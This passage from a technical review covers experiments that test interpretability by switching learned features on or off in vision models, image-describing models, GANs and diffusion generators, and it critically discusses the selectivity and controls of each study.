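where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $w_k$ the head's weights for that output. The importance of a feature is then its average strength multiplied by $d_i\cdot w_k$. A feature with an average strength of 0.5 and an overlap of 2 with the weights for "rabbit" has an importance of 1. Suppressing it would lower the rabbit score by 1 on average, so for a linear head this calculation gives the same answer as an ablation. It gives no information about how many labels would change.

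Classification drew on a wide range of features, while segmentation and depth drew on narrower groups. All 50 of the most important features for segmentation were active along object edges. The features for depth fell mainly into three families: lines that converge with distance, shadows and soft changes in light, and transitions between fine and coarse texture.

The edge features are surprising because, in the sand experiment, a feature that filled a whole region controlled that region's label. Edge features may rank higher for the task as a whole because each can help the head with many classes, whereas "sand" helps with only one. If so, suppressing an edge feature should change labels along outlines but not in the interiors. That would be a good test of selectivity. Another would be to suppress a shadow feature and check whether the estimated depth changes only where there are shadows.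 A depth head is simple enough for this test. The one in *DINOv2* (2023) is a linear layer that assigns depths to 256 equal bins.

For classification, the most important features for several classes included some that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. The one for rabbits is active on many patches of a rabbit picture except those that contain the rabbit, and it stops being active if the rabbit is removed. Someone who saw only a heat map of this feature might conclude that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them. Editing background patches can therefore change the model's information about the rabbit, so a researcher can't always tell from a feature's position whether an effect is on the intended object.

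Their results also count against the claim that features are generally independent. Strong overlap was more common between directions in the dictionary than between random directions, and the 100 most important features for each task overlapped with one another more than randomly chosen features did. The features that a task uses most may therefore be the hardest to edit separately. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Pushing "white shirt" far below zero would then do much the same as adding "black shirt", so a researcher would be wrong to treat the result as the effect of suppressing "white shirt" alone. The sand experiment used a different dictionary, whose features may overlap more or less than these.

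Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines objects on request, would be a natural model to try such edits on. *SegCompass* (2026) combines SAM's image encoder with a language model and an SAE. The SAE breaks the activations for the image, the request and the model's written reasoning into features that help produce a heat map and then a mask. Editing those features would test how *SegCompass* gets from a request to a mask, not what SAM relies on.

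### Removing and replacing objects in a description

Models that describe images usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into tokens, a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes the text. Researchers can therefore judge an edit to the image tokens by which words change in the description.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of success rates for local edits. They used an existing SAE for the language model's text activations because its features had published descriptions such as "cat". Image tokens don't normally fit such an SAE well, so they trained the projector with an added penalty for image tokens that the SAE reconstructed poorly. To remove an object, they subtracted its feature's decoder direction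 from the tokens inside the object's box. To replace it, they added the new object's direction to those tokens.

The test used 100 photographs in which the object to be removed or replaced covered between 2% and 30% of the image. A language model judged each new description. An edit failed if the description still mentioned the old object or, for a replacement, left out the new one. Successful edits scored 2 if the description had no invented details and 1 if it did.

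| Edited system | Removal: clean / invented details / failed | Replacement: clean / invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned projector, DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| Ordinary projector, DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| Aligned projector, CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| SAE on CLIP's whole-image vector, all patches edited | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| SAE on CLIP's patches, object's patches edited | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |

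Selectivity needs its own measure because an edit can remove the target object and still leave invented details in the description. Editing the aligned DINOv2 system removed the object from 96 descriptions, and editing the SAE on CLIP's whole-image vector removed it from 95, but the first edit left 47 descriptions free of invented details and the second left only 11. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement. These are increases in the mean score, from 1.06 to 1.43 and from 0.99 to 1.46 respectively, rather than success rates.

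Even with the best system, about half of the removals led to descriptions with made-up details. When Kravets and colleagues removed the cat from a picture of a cat on a couch, the new description had a person on the couch in a white shirt and a red scarf. When they removed "chocolate" from a girl's cookie, the new description said she had a sandwich and a large amount of food on her face. Replacing the cat with a dog worked much better, and the description still mentioned the couch and pillow.

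The scoring probably makes the edits look more selective than they are, because it penalises invented details but not lost ones. A description that dropped the cat, the couch and the pillow could still count as clean. Editing only the patches inside the object's box also helps keep the background unchanged.

Local edits worked poorly with CLIP, probably because its features are often most active outside the objects they describe. For features whose descriptions matched an object in the picture, the most active token lay inside that object's box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2 and 20.1% with CLIP. Subtracting "cat" only from the patches that show the cat therefore misses much of what CLIP has encoded about it. Subtracting it everywhere reaches that information but also changes the rest of the scene. One attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog this way produced a person in a blue jacket by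 a fence.

With an ordinary projector, which had not been trained to fit the SAE, the same edit failed in 88 of 100 removals. Most of the success therefore depends on training that made the model easier to edit, much as a concept bottleneck does. The successful edits show that the aligned model uses these directions when it describes a picture, but they give little evidence about whether ordinary image-describing models do.

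### Swapping a colour or a whole object

Savietto and colleagues tried their direction swaps on three existing models, without retraining them. They used 60 real photographs, ten for each of six colours. For each photograph, they swapped in each of the other five colours, for a total of 300 swaps per model. With directions averaged from synthetic pictures, Qwen2.5-VL named the new colour in 84.7% of swaps, InternVL2.5 in 88.4% and Gemma 3 in 95.7%. These results are impressive, given that the directions came from flat coloured shapes and had to work on real flowers and other objects in varied light.

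Since the question was only about the object's colour, a swap that turned the whole scene blue would have counted as a success. In the paper's stricter test, which required the new shape to replace the old one and a third shape to stay the same, the success rate fell to 78.1% for Qwen, 35.9% for InternVL and 75.3% for Gemma. The caption of the results table leaves out the condition about the third shape.

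Part of the difficulty follows from the geometry. The direction for a red square overlaps with those for other red things and other squares. As a simplified case, suppose that each object's direction is an equal mixture of perpendicular directions for its colour and shape:

$$v_{\text{red square}} = \frac{r+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v_{\text{blue triangle}} = \frac{b+t}{\sqrt2}$$

A red circle elsewhere in the picture has the vector $h = (r+c)/\sqrt2$. Its projection on "red square" is $h\cdot v_{\text{red square}} = 0.5$, so the swap changes it to

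$$h' = \frac{0.5\,r + c - 0.5\,s + 0.5\,b + 0.5\,t}{\sqrt2}$$

The circle is now half red and half blue, with some triangle added. The edit removed and added exactly the right directions for the red square, but it also changed the circle because both shapes were red. Restricting the swap to the square's patches would avoid some of this.

The same overlap seems to cause errors in the unedited models too. When asked whether a picture contained a purple heart, for example, they made more mistakes if another shape in the picture had a direction similar to the purple heart's. For pictures that did contain the target, accuracy had a correlation of between −0.90 and −0.97 with the similarity between the target's direction and that of the closest distractor. This links the edited directions to how the models behave on ordinary inputs, though it doesn't prove that the overlap causes the errors.

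Directions from trained linear probes did much worse. They changed the colour in 3.7% of swaps for both Qwen and Gemma, and their success rate on the strict test was 0% to 2% across the three models. A probe can learn a pattern that helps detect "red" without finding a direction that the language model uses for red.

### Removing one topic from a caption

A single SAE feature often doesn't cover a whole topic, because several related features may represent it. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore suppress clusters of features in CLIP's vision encoder, which supplies the image tokens for the LLaVA-Next model.

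One method starts with a caption the model has written. For each word, it multiplies every feature's strength in each patch by the attention weight between the word and that patch, and keeps the 20 features that score highest. It then groups features that are prominent for the same words. For a caption of an underwater photograph, this gave four clusters that matched the caption's four main topics. Setting the features in one cluster to zero removed its topic from the caption and left the other three in place.

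This is the clearest example of an edit changing only the matching part of a description, but it is one picture, and the paper gives no success rate. The method also uses the caption to choose the clusters, then tests them on the same picture and prompt. Suppressing the same cluster in other pictures, or asking a new question about the original picture, would be a harder test.

In another example, the model answered that an elderly person with a walker was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and the answer changed to "standing" only after Lim and colleagues had completed two rounds of finding and suppressing such features. Stopping after one round could have led them to conclude wrongly that the model was not relying on these features.

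### What the language model adds

Kravets and colleagues suggest that subtracting "cat" leaves a gap in the image tokens, which the language model fills with something plausible for a couch. That would explain the person in the red scarf, who is not in the photograph. If so, the edit to the image features may have been quite selective, and the side effect arose later, in the language model. A segmentation head is less able to add content this way because it can only choose a label for each patch from a fixed list.

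Conversely, the description can leave out things that are still in the image tokens. The edit in the replacement experiment adds "dog" without subtracting "cat", so when the cat disappears from the text, its features may still be there, outweighed by the dog features. Lim and colleagues found something similar when they gave an unedited model the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although features related to rabbits were also active. Suppressing the duck features and strengthening the rabbit ones changed the description to a rabbit.

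Each type of output gives only partial evidence of whether an edit was selective. A segmentation map covers the whole picture, so it is the best of the three for locating side effects, but it misses changes that don't alter a label and anything outside its list of classes. A description can show an unexpected side effect, such as a scarf, but it mentions only part of the scene even before the edit. An answer covers only the subject of the question. For image-describing models, asking a fixed set of questions about every object in the scene before and after each edit would catch losses that a caption misses.

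The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, LLaVA-Next wrongly chose the surface, even though features for knitted gloves were active and the model's attention was on the hand. When the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten" instead, the model answered correctly for the same picture. Suppressing "gloves" might therefore have changed the answer under the second wording but not the first.

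## What happens when features are switched off or on in a model that generates images?

If a researcher switches off a feature named "tree" in an image generator, they can see in the generated picture whether the trees vanish and whether the buildings or sky are damaged. A written description would leave out most of the scene. The generator's "tree" unit becomes active before the picture exists, so it may help to put the tree there, whereas a classifier's "tree" unit responds to a tree already in the photograph.

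### Removing objects from generated rooms

The first experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It learns by competing with a second network, which tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a generator trained on photographs without object labels has internal variables for objects such as trees and doors, and whether those variables cause the objects to appear or only accompany them.

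*GAN Dissection* studied generators that each produced one type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. It found candidate units by comparing each unit's activity with a segmentation of the generated image, much as *Network Dissection* did for classifiers. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and materials, seen from many viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34.

To test for causes, they switched a set of units $U$ off by setting it to zero, and on by setting it to a constant, the units' average activity at places where the object appears. The average causal effect on an object $c$ is

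$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ measures how much of the picture the segmentation model labels as $c$. There are far too many possible sets of 20 units to test them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each of the layer's 512 units a weight between 0 and 1, edited every unit in proportion to its weight, and adjusted the weights to increase the effect while a penalty kept them small. They then kept the 20 units with the largest weights and used the same 20 for every picture.

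In images of conference rooms, switching off the 20 units for people removed most of the people. Curtains and windows, each with their own set of 20 units, were about as easy to remove. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are hard to remove from conference rooms because the generator has learned that these rooms always have chairs, whereas curtains are optional. This is plausible, but the number of units could also explain it. In a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave 45. If chairs have as many units, they might survive because the edit missed most of them. Switching off every matching unit, instead of a fixed 20, would help to separate the two explanations.

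Another weakness is that the score used to choose the units combines two tests, so a set of units can score well by passing only one. Suppose switching a set on raises the area of doors from 1% to 6% of the picture, and switching it off leaves the area at 1%. The score is 5 percentage points, although the units were not necessary for any door. The conference-room results avoid this problem because they count only the pixels that disappeared when units were switched off.

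Bau and colleagues returned to this question in their 2020 paper, which also covers the ski-resort classifier. This time they chose the 20 units that best matched trees in a model that generates images of churches, without first checking how the units affected the images. Removing these units reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been.

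The researchers take the newly visible walls as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows, including what stands behind the tree. But there may have been no hidden wall before the edit. The edited layer is only an 8 × 8 grid, and all the fine detail comes from later layers, which may have filled the gap with a plausible wall once the tree signal was gone. The language model that put a person on the couch after researchers removed the cat may have done something similar.

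### Doors appear on buildings but not in the sky

Switching units on, rather than off, tests whether the same edit has the same effect wherever it is made. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 "door" units at one grid position at a time. Each new door had a size, material and orientation that suited the building around it. In the sky or on a tree, usually nothing happened.

The 2020 paper tested adding a door at every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors were easiest to add on top of a window and almost impossible to add in trees or sky. The effect of the units therefore depends on the surrounding scene, which supports the idea that the generator models how objects fit together.

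The 2018 study traced the edit through the later layers to see where the difference arises. An identical change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the network, peaking at layer 12, and had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows that later layers respond differently in the two places, but not why. The sky could stay empty because the generator has learned to suppress misplaced doors, or because a "door" signal surrounded by sky is so unlike anything in training that the later layers don't respond to it.

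Making a door appear by switching units on also doesn't show how the generator makes its usual doors. Researchers can check whether the same units are active when an ordinary door appears, and whether the door disappears when they are switched off. The units for trees are active where trees appear, and removing them takes away about half of the tree area. This is good evidence that the generator relies on those units, at least for the part that disappears.

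Objects that remain after a unit is switched off may come from other units. Bau and colleagues found that unit 314 in a generator of kitchen images matched windows, and that a simple threshold on its activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. However, the generator also produced large windows while the unit was inactive. Switching off unit 314 could not remove those windows, because the unit contributed nothing to them, but that doesn't show that it has no role in the others.

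### Units that spoil the picture

Some units seem to cause visible flaws. For each of the 512 units in a layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated it most. They picked 20 units whose pictures had obvious distortions. This took about ten minutes. Switching those units off removed the distortions and left the rest of the pictures unchanged.

| Units switched off | Distance from real photographs | People preferring the edited picture |
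|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 "artifact" units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The random control is not quite fair, because the test used pictures in which the artifact units, but not necessarily the random ones, were especially active. Still, damage alone is unlikely to make a picture more realistic, so the direction of the change is convincing even without a perfectly matched control.

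A model can rely on something that makes its output worse. The generator ordinarily uses these units to produce these particular pictures, but removing them improves the pictures.

An automatic search did fairly well at finding the units that cause visible flaws. For each unit, Bau and colleagues took the 10,000 generated images that activated it most, out of 200,000, and computed their distance from real photographs. Of the 20 units whose images were furthest from real photographs, 10 were also on the list made by hand.

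### Features in a diffusion model

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The same network runs at every step, so a researcher has to decide when to edit a feature as well as where. Some newer versions need only one to four steps, which makes them easier to study.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study SDXL Turbo, one of these models, in *One-Step is Enough*. Text enters its image-making network, called a U-Net, through 11 transformer blocks. They trained a separate SAE for each of the four blocks that affected the picture most. Each SAE decomposes the update that its block adds to the activations, rather than the activations themselves, so each feature describes something the block contributes. For each block, the training data consisted of a 16 × 16 grid of updates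 from each of 1.5 million prompts, or 384 million vectors. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which 160 were active at each position.

To edit a feature, Surkov and colleagues change the update at position $(i,j)$ to

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f$$

where $f$ is the feature's decoder direction and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edit at that position. A positive value switches the feature on and a negative one switches it off. In their interactive tool, a user paints the region to edit and chooses a strength. Subtracting a chosen amount can push a weak feature well below zero, so it is not quite the same as suppression.

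The full SDXL model needs an extra adjustment. At each step, it runs on the picture once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the two results. A feature added to both runs largely drops out of that difference, so Surkov and colleagues add it in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without. Without this adjustment, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature has little effect.

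### Moving features from one picture to another

Hand-painted edits can show that a feature has a visible effect, but it is easy to pick only the examples that worked. Surkov and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, RIEBench. Each test starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" instead of "pig". The model generates both pictures from the same random noise, and a segmentation model marks the pig and the bunny. The researchers rank features by how much larger their share of the total activity is in one animal than in the other. They then generate the bunny again, adding some of the pig's features and subtracting some of the bunny's.

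A good edit makes the new picture match the pig prompt while changing the bunny picture as little as possible. CLIP measures the match, and LPIPS measures the visual difference between the two pictures. The benchmark covers nine kinds of change, including colour, pose, material and style. Surkov and colleagues started with 50 candidates for each kind and kept only the 296 in which both pictures showed the right things and the segmentation was correct.

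For every kind of change except deleting an object, editing SAE features produced pictures that matched the new prompt more closely than editing the model's own neurons did, at the same amount of visual change. When the task was to delete an object, the object often moved to another part of the picture instead. The prompt still included the object, so the rest of the network could generate it wherever the edit had not reached. This is evidence that the removed features affected the object's position, but not that the model needed them to produce the object.

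A much simpler method, which doesn't use an SAE, was also highly effective. It subtracts the whole block update inside the bunny and adds the update from the pig. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more features, their edit approached this one, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, because all the features together add up to the reconstructed update. The advantage of the SAE is that a researcher can make a more limited change by transferring only a few features.

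The benchmark provides less evidence about individual features. If 160 features together turn part of a bunny into a pig, the set is sufficient for the change, but any one of them could be mislabeled or have no effect.

### Different blocks for different kinds of change

Surkov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected features came from each block. A late block, up.0.1, supplied the most for changes of colour, material, background and style, while the block just before it, up.0.0, supplied the most for changes to objects and their details. Few features came from the middle block. Their hand-made edits gave similar results and suggested that an early block, down.2.1, controls the overall composition.

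Yet down.2.1 also supplied few features in the benchmark, which surprised Surkov and colleagues. The test's design may explain this, because both pictures start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt. Their compositions are probably similar already, so a block that controls composition would have little to transfer. The counts also reflect which features differed between the pictures, and a feature can differ without having much effect. Editing one block at a time and comparing the results would test specialisation more directly.

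Surkov and colleagues trained the SAEs only on one-step generation, but the features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step process and in the multi-step SDXL model. The SAEs still explained most of the variation in the activations at every step, and after the first few steps, largely the same features stayed active from one step to the next. SDXL Turbo is a compressed version of SDXL, so the two models probably share many internal directions. The transfer is weaker evidence that unrelated models would share them. The researchers trained a new SAE for FLUX Schnell, which has a different architecture.

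### Editing the prompt's representation

A researcher can also edit the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors for the image-making network. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, use SAEs to steer Stable Diffusion this way and describe the method as a complement to editing the U-Net.

Suppressing a feature in the text encoder tests a different hypothesis from suppressing one in the network that makes the image. Suppose the prompt is "a snowy street in winter", and a researcher suppresses "snow" in the text encoder. If the snow disappears, the picture depended on that information in the prompt. If it stays, the image network may have added snow because winter streets in its training pictures usually had some. Either way, the edit is closer to rewriting the prompt than to testing a "snow" feature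 in the image network.

Suppressing "snow" in the U-Net leaves the prompt's representation unchanged, so a later block or step can get the same information from the text again. If snow still appears in the image, it may have come back this way. Editing the text encoder and the U-Net, separately and then together, would show whether one was compensating for the other. Only the U-Net edit can directly target a particular place, such as one roof, because the words in a prompt have no position in the image.

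### Does a feature that looks right control the picture?

The example pictures for a feature may all show red dresses, but adding the feature to a green dress may not turn it red. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features have the effects their example pictures suggest. They trained 150 SAEs, one for every combination of two image generators, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Both generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, are one-step diffusion models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. Each SAE had 18,432 features.

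Their method selects a feature by its appearance alone:

1. For each feature, find the 64 generated pictures that activate it most, and cut out the patch where it is strongest in each.
2. Turn the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, a model that matches pictures with text much as CLIP does, and average them. Patches with stronger activations count for more.
3. Turn a request such as "red dress" into a vector with the same model, and choose the feature whose average patch is closest to it.

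The method never looks at the feature's effect before choosing it. Xu and colleagues then add its decoder direction $\hat u$ to the activations inside the dress:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R\,\hat u$$

Here $R$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and step, so $\rho = 0.1$ adds a vector about a tenth that long. The experiments tested ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5.

Searching for the feature closest to "red dress" may return one that represents dresses rather than redness, as Xu and colleagues found in one dictionary. They therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and looks for the feature closest to the difference.

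The benchmark has 100 target concepts, with 20 each for colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and state or shape. Each concept has ten contexts. In five, the prompt doesn't mention the attribute, and in the other five it asks for a competing one, such as a green dress when the target is red. Xu and colleagues ran the resulting 1,000 cases with three random seeds and 15 dictionaries per generator. They also reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries in SANA, the multi-step model that SANA-Sprint was derived from.

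In the table, the first number in each cell is the increase in SigLIP 2's score for how well the edited region matches the request. The second is the visual change outside the region. Both are in thousandths, and the first two rows are averages over the 15 dictionaries.

| Edit | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, direct search | 21.8 / 161 | 17.9 / 58 | 19.8 / 222 |
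| One feature, contrastive search | 30.6 / 160 | 19.9 / 52 | 28.4 / 239 |
| Direction computed from paired pictures | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |

The third row shows a demanding comparison. This method generates a second picture from a prompt that asks for the red dress, then uses the average difference between the activations of the two dresses as the direction. A single feature from the contrastive search achieved 69% to 82% of this method's gain on average, without using the second picture. The best dictionaries reached 78% to 86%. Changes of colour and pattern were the easiest, while changes of state or shape, such as opening a closed umbrella, were harder.

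These gains are averages, and Xu and colleagues give no success rate, so the results don't show how often a feature that looks right turns the dress red. An average gain of 30 could mean a moderate improvement in nearly every case, or a large improvement in some cases and none in the rest.

The gains are probably also inflated because Xu and colleagues used whichever of the ten strengths scored best for each picture. If a useless direction moved the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten independent tries would still gain about 15 on average. The ten strengths are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but measuring it would require an edit along a random direction, which the benchmark doesn't include. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 to choose both the feature and the strength and to score the result, so an edit that exploited a quirk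 of that model would look like a success.

The contrastive search provides better evidence because the direct search had the same advantages. The contrastive search produced larger average gains in all 45 comparisons, one for each dictionary in each of the three models. The choice of feature therefore matters, and a feature that represents the object in a request is often worse for changing an attribute of that object. Xu and colleagues connect this to a distinction in language model research between features that respond to a concept and features that produce it when edited.

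Larger gains did not reliably come with fewer side effects. The contrastive search reduced changes outside the region for 14 of the 15 Nitro dictionaries but increased them for all 15 SANA dictionaries. In one example, doubling the edit's strength from 0.15 to 0.30 made a dress no redder and nearly doubled the change elsewhere. Rewriting the prompt changed the surroundings much more than any feature edit did, but this comparison favors the feature edits because they applied only to the dress.

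### Suppressing an artistic style

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove styles such as mosaic and watercolour. For each of ten styles, they chose the feature whose share of total activity was largest in that style compared with the others. After the edit, a classifier judged whether 40 pictures in the style still belonged to it. For each generator, the table shows the dictionary that suppressed the styles best while keeping average accuracy on other styles and on objects above 90%.

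| Style | No longer recognised, SANA-Sprint | No longer recognised, Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70% | 10% |
| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| **Average** | **53.8%** | **44.0%** |
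| **Average with another style's feature** | **3.5%** | **1.2%** |

In SANA-Sprint, switching off one feature per style removed the style from most pictures for six styles but had almost no effect on three others. All ten features had passed the same selection test, so a feature's activity in a style did not reliably predict whether switching it off would remove that style. The three styles that barely changed may depend on several features, or on features that the dictionary did not capture well.

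The control is weaker than the gap in the averages suggests, because each edit acts only where its feature exceeds a threshold, and a feature for another style may rarely do so. It was still useful with another SANA-Sprint dictionary, where the intended features suppressed 89.0% of the pictures but features for the wrong styles suppressed 49.5%, so about half of the apparent success was not specific to the style.

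The strength of the edit also makes dictionaries hard to compare. When a feature exceeds the threshold, the method multiplies its strength by minus its average strength in the style. A feature with an average of 3 and a current strength of 2 goes to −6, so the edit does more than test whether the feature is necessary. The multiplier depends on the units of the SAE. One way of preparing the activations makes them about 34 times larger than another, which should also make the multiplier larger. The larger scale gave more suppression in all six comparisons between dictionaries of the same type and generator, so part of the difference between dictionaries may come from the strength of the edit.

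Some edited pictures counted as successes because the classifier assigned them to another style, although they still visibly had the original brushwork or mosaic pattern. Even in the chosen Nitro dictionary, suppressing "Pencil Drawing" reduced accuracy on the other nine styles to 77.8%, a drop that can't be seen in the average over all ten edits.

### Where a concept enters an autoregressive model

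Autoregressive image models build a picture from a sequence of predictions. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a kind that starts with a very coarse grid and then predicts finer and finer ones, each based on the prompt and the coarser grids before it. They looked for the sites in this process where the words for a concept have their effect. A site is a combination of a layer, a scale (one of the grids) and a position in that grid.

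They scored each site by how much information it takes from the concept's words. For a single part of the attention mechanism, the score of position $p$ is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j \in I_c} a_{p,j}\,v_j \Big\rVert$$

where $I_c$ is the set of words for the concept, $a_{p,j}$ is the attention that position $p$ gives to word $j$, and $v_j$ is the information that the word passes on. The full score combines all such parts, and an average over many prompts reduces the influence of any one scene.

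A high score shows where information arrives, which is still only a correlation with the finished picture. To test for an effect, Jiang and colleagues changed the text input at the 5% of sites with the highest scores. For "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", those sites received the text "a person walking in a snowy forest", while all other sites kept the original. They compared this with the same swap at random sites and at the sites with the lowest scores. These are the results for Infinity, one of the models they tested, averaged over 500 prompts and measured as similarity according to CLIP:

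| Sites edited | Match to the concept | Match to the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Editing the highest-scoring sites reduced the match to the concept about three times as much as editing random ones and left the background almost unchanged. An exhaustive search for the best combination of layer and scale did only slightly better, lowering the match by 0.102 compared with 0.099 for the highest-scoring sites. The top 5% of sites for a given concept stayed largely the same from prompt to prompt, overlapping by about 84%. The overlap between different concepts averaged 4.4%, compared with about 2.6% for random sets of the same size.

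Oddly, the random control damaged the background more than the concept, although both prompts describe the same snowy forest. Perhaps scattering two different prompts across the network disrupts the picture in general. Random sites also fall mostly on the finer grids, which have far more positions, whereas Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the targeted signal lies in the first two scales. Choosing random sites from the same layers and scales as the targeted ones would show whether the exact positions matter, or mainly how early the edits happen.

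The edit also degrades other pictures. When Jiang and colleagues used it to suppress nudity in Infinity, nudity detections over 4,703 prompts fell from 211 to 55. But the FID for pictures generated from ordinary captions rose from 29.3 to 52.4, so the edit was less selective than it appeared from the background scores.

Unlike the SAE experiments, this one doesn't change any features. It shows where the model uses the word "Batman", but not which direction in the activations represents him. The swap also removes only one source of the concept, even at the right sites. If the prompt also mentioned a black cape, a pointed mask and Gotham City, the model might still draw Batman from those clues.

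## Does changing the image itself point to the same features?

A researcher can recolour the jay grey in the photograph instead of suppressing "blue feathers" inside the network. If the label changes, the model depends on something the recolouring removed. This test requires no SAE or access to the activations, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Researchers don't have to guess what the edited feature stands for, because they can see the change by comparing the two pictures.

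But an image edit changes every feature that responds to the blue. If $s$ is the class score and $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$, the two tests measure roughly

$$\Delta s_{\text{image}} \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_i}\,\Delta f_i, \qquad \Delta s_{\text{internal}} \approx -\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_k}\,f_k$$

where $k$ is the one feature that the internal edit suppresses. Suppose recolouring the jay lowers "blue feathers" from 2 to 0 and "jay's wing" from 3 to 1, and each unit of either feature adds 1 to the score. The image edit then lowers the score by 4, and suppressing "blue feathers" lowers it by 2. The image edit shows how much the blue matters in total, and the internal edit shows how much one feature contributes.

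### Why not just compare photographs?

Properties often occur together in photographs, so comparing a model's outputs on photographs with and without a property can mislead, although it is easier than editing images. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dataset in which most pictures of bicycles also contain cars. The classifier's "bicycle" score will be higher on pictures with cars even if the classifier ignores cars, a problem statisticians call confounding.

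The causal concept effect avoids it by comparing pictures that differ only in the concept $C$:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the image and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula gives the difference in output between images that happen to have the concept and images that don't.

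Goyal and colleagues tested this on pictures in which they controlled the concept exactly. In one set, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the colour red. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the scene.

| How often the concept appeared in the two classes | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
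|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the observed difference wrongly suggests that the classifier used colour. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, whose score doesn't measure the size of an effect.

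For ordinary photographs, someone has to produce the altered picture. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to do this, and its errors affected the results. The estimate in the last row was 0.65 when the generative model made both pictures in each pair, but 0.35 when one of them was a real photograph. A generative model can also learn the confounding and add a car whenever it draws a bicycle.

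### Shape or texture?

The longest-running debate about image edits is whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but that could have been just because their training included no drawings.

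They therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs. They used an algorithm called style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the networks classified correctly. People and networks then had to choose one category for each image.

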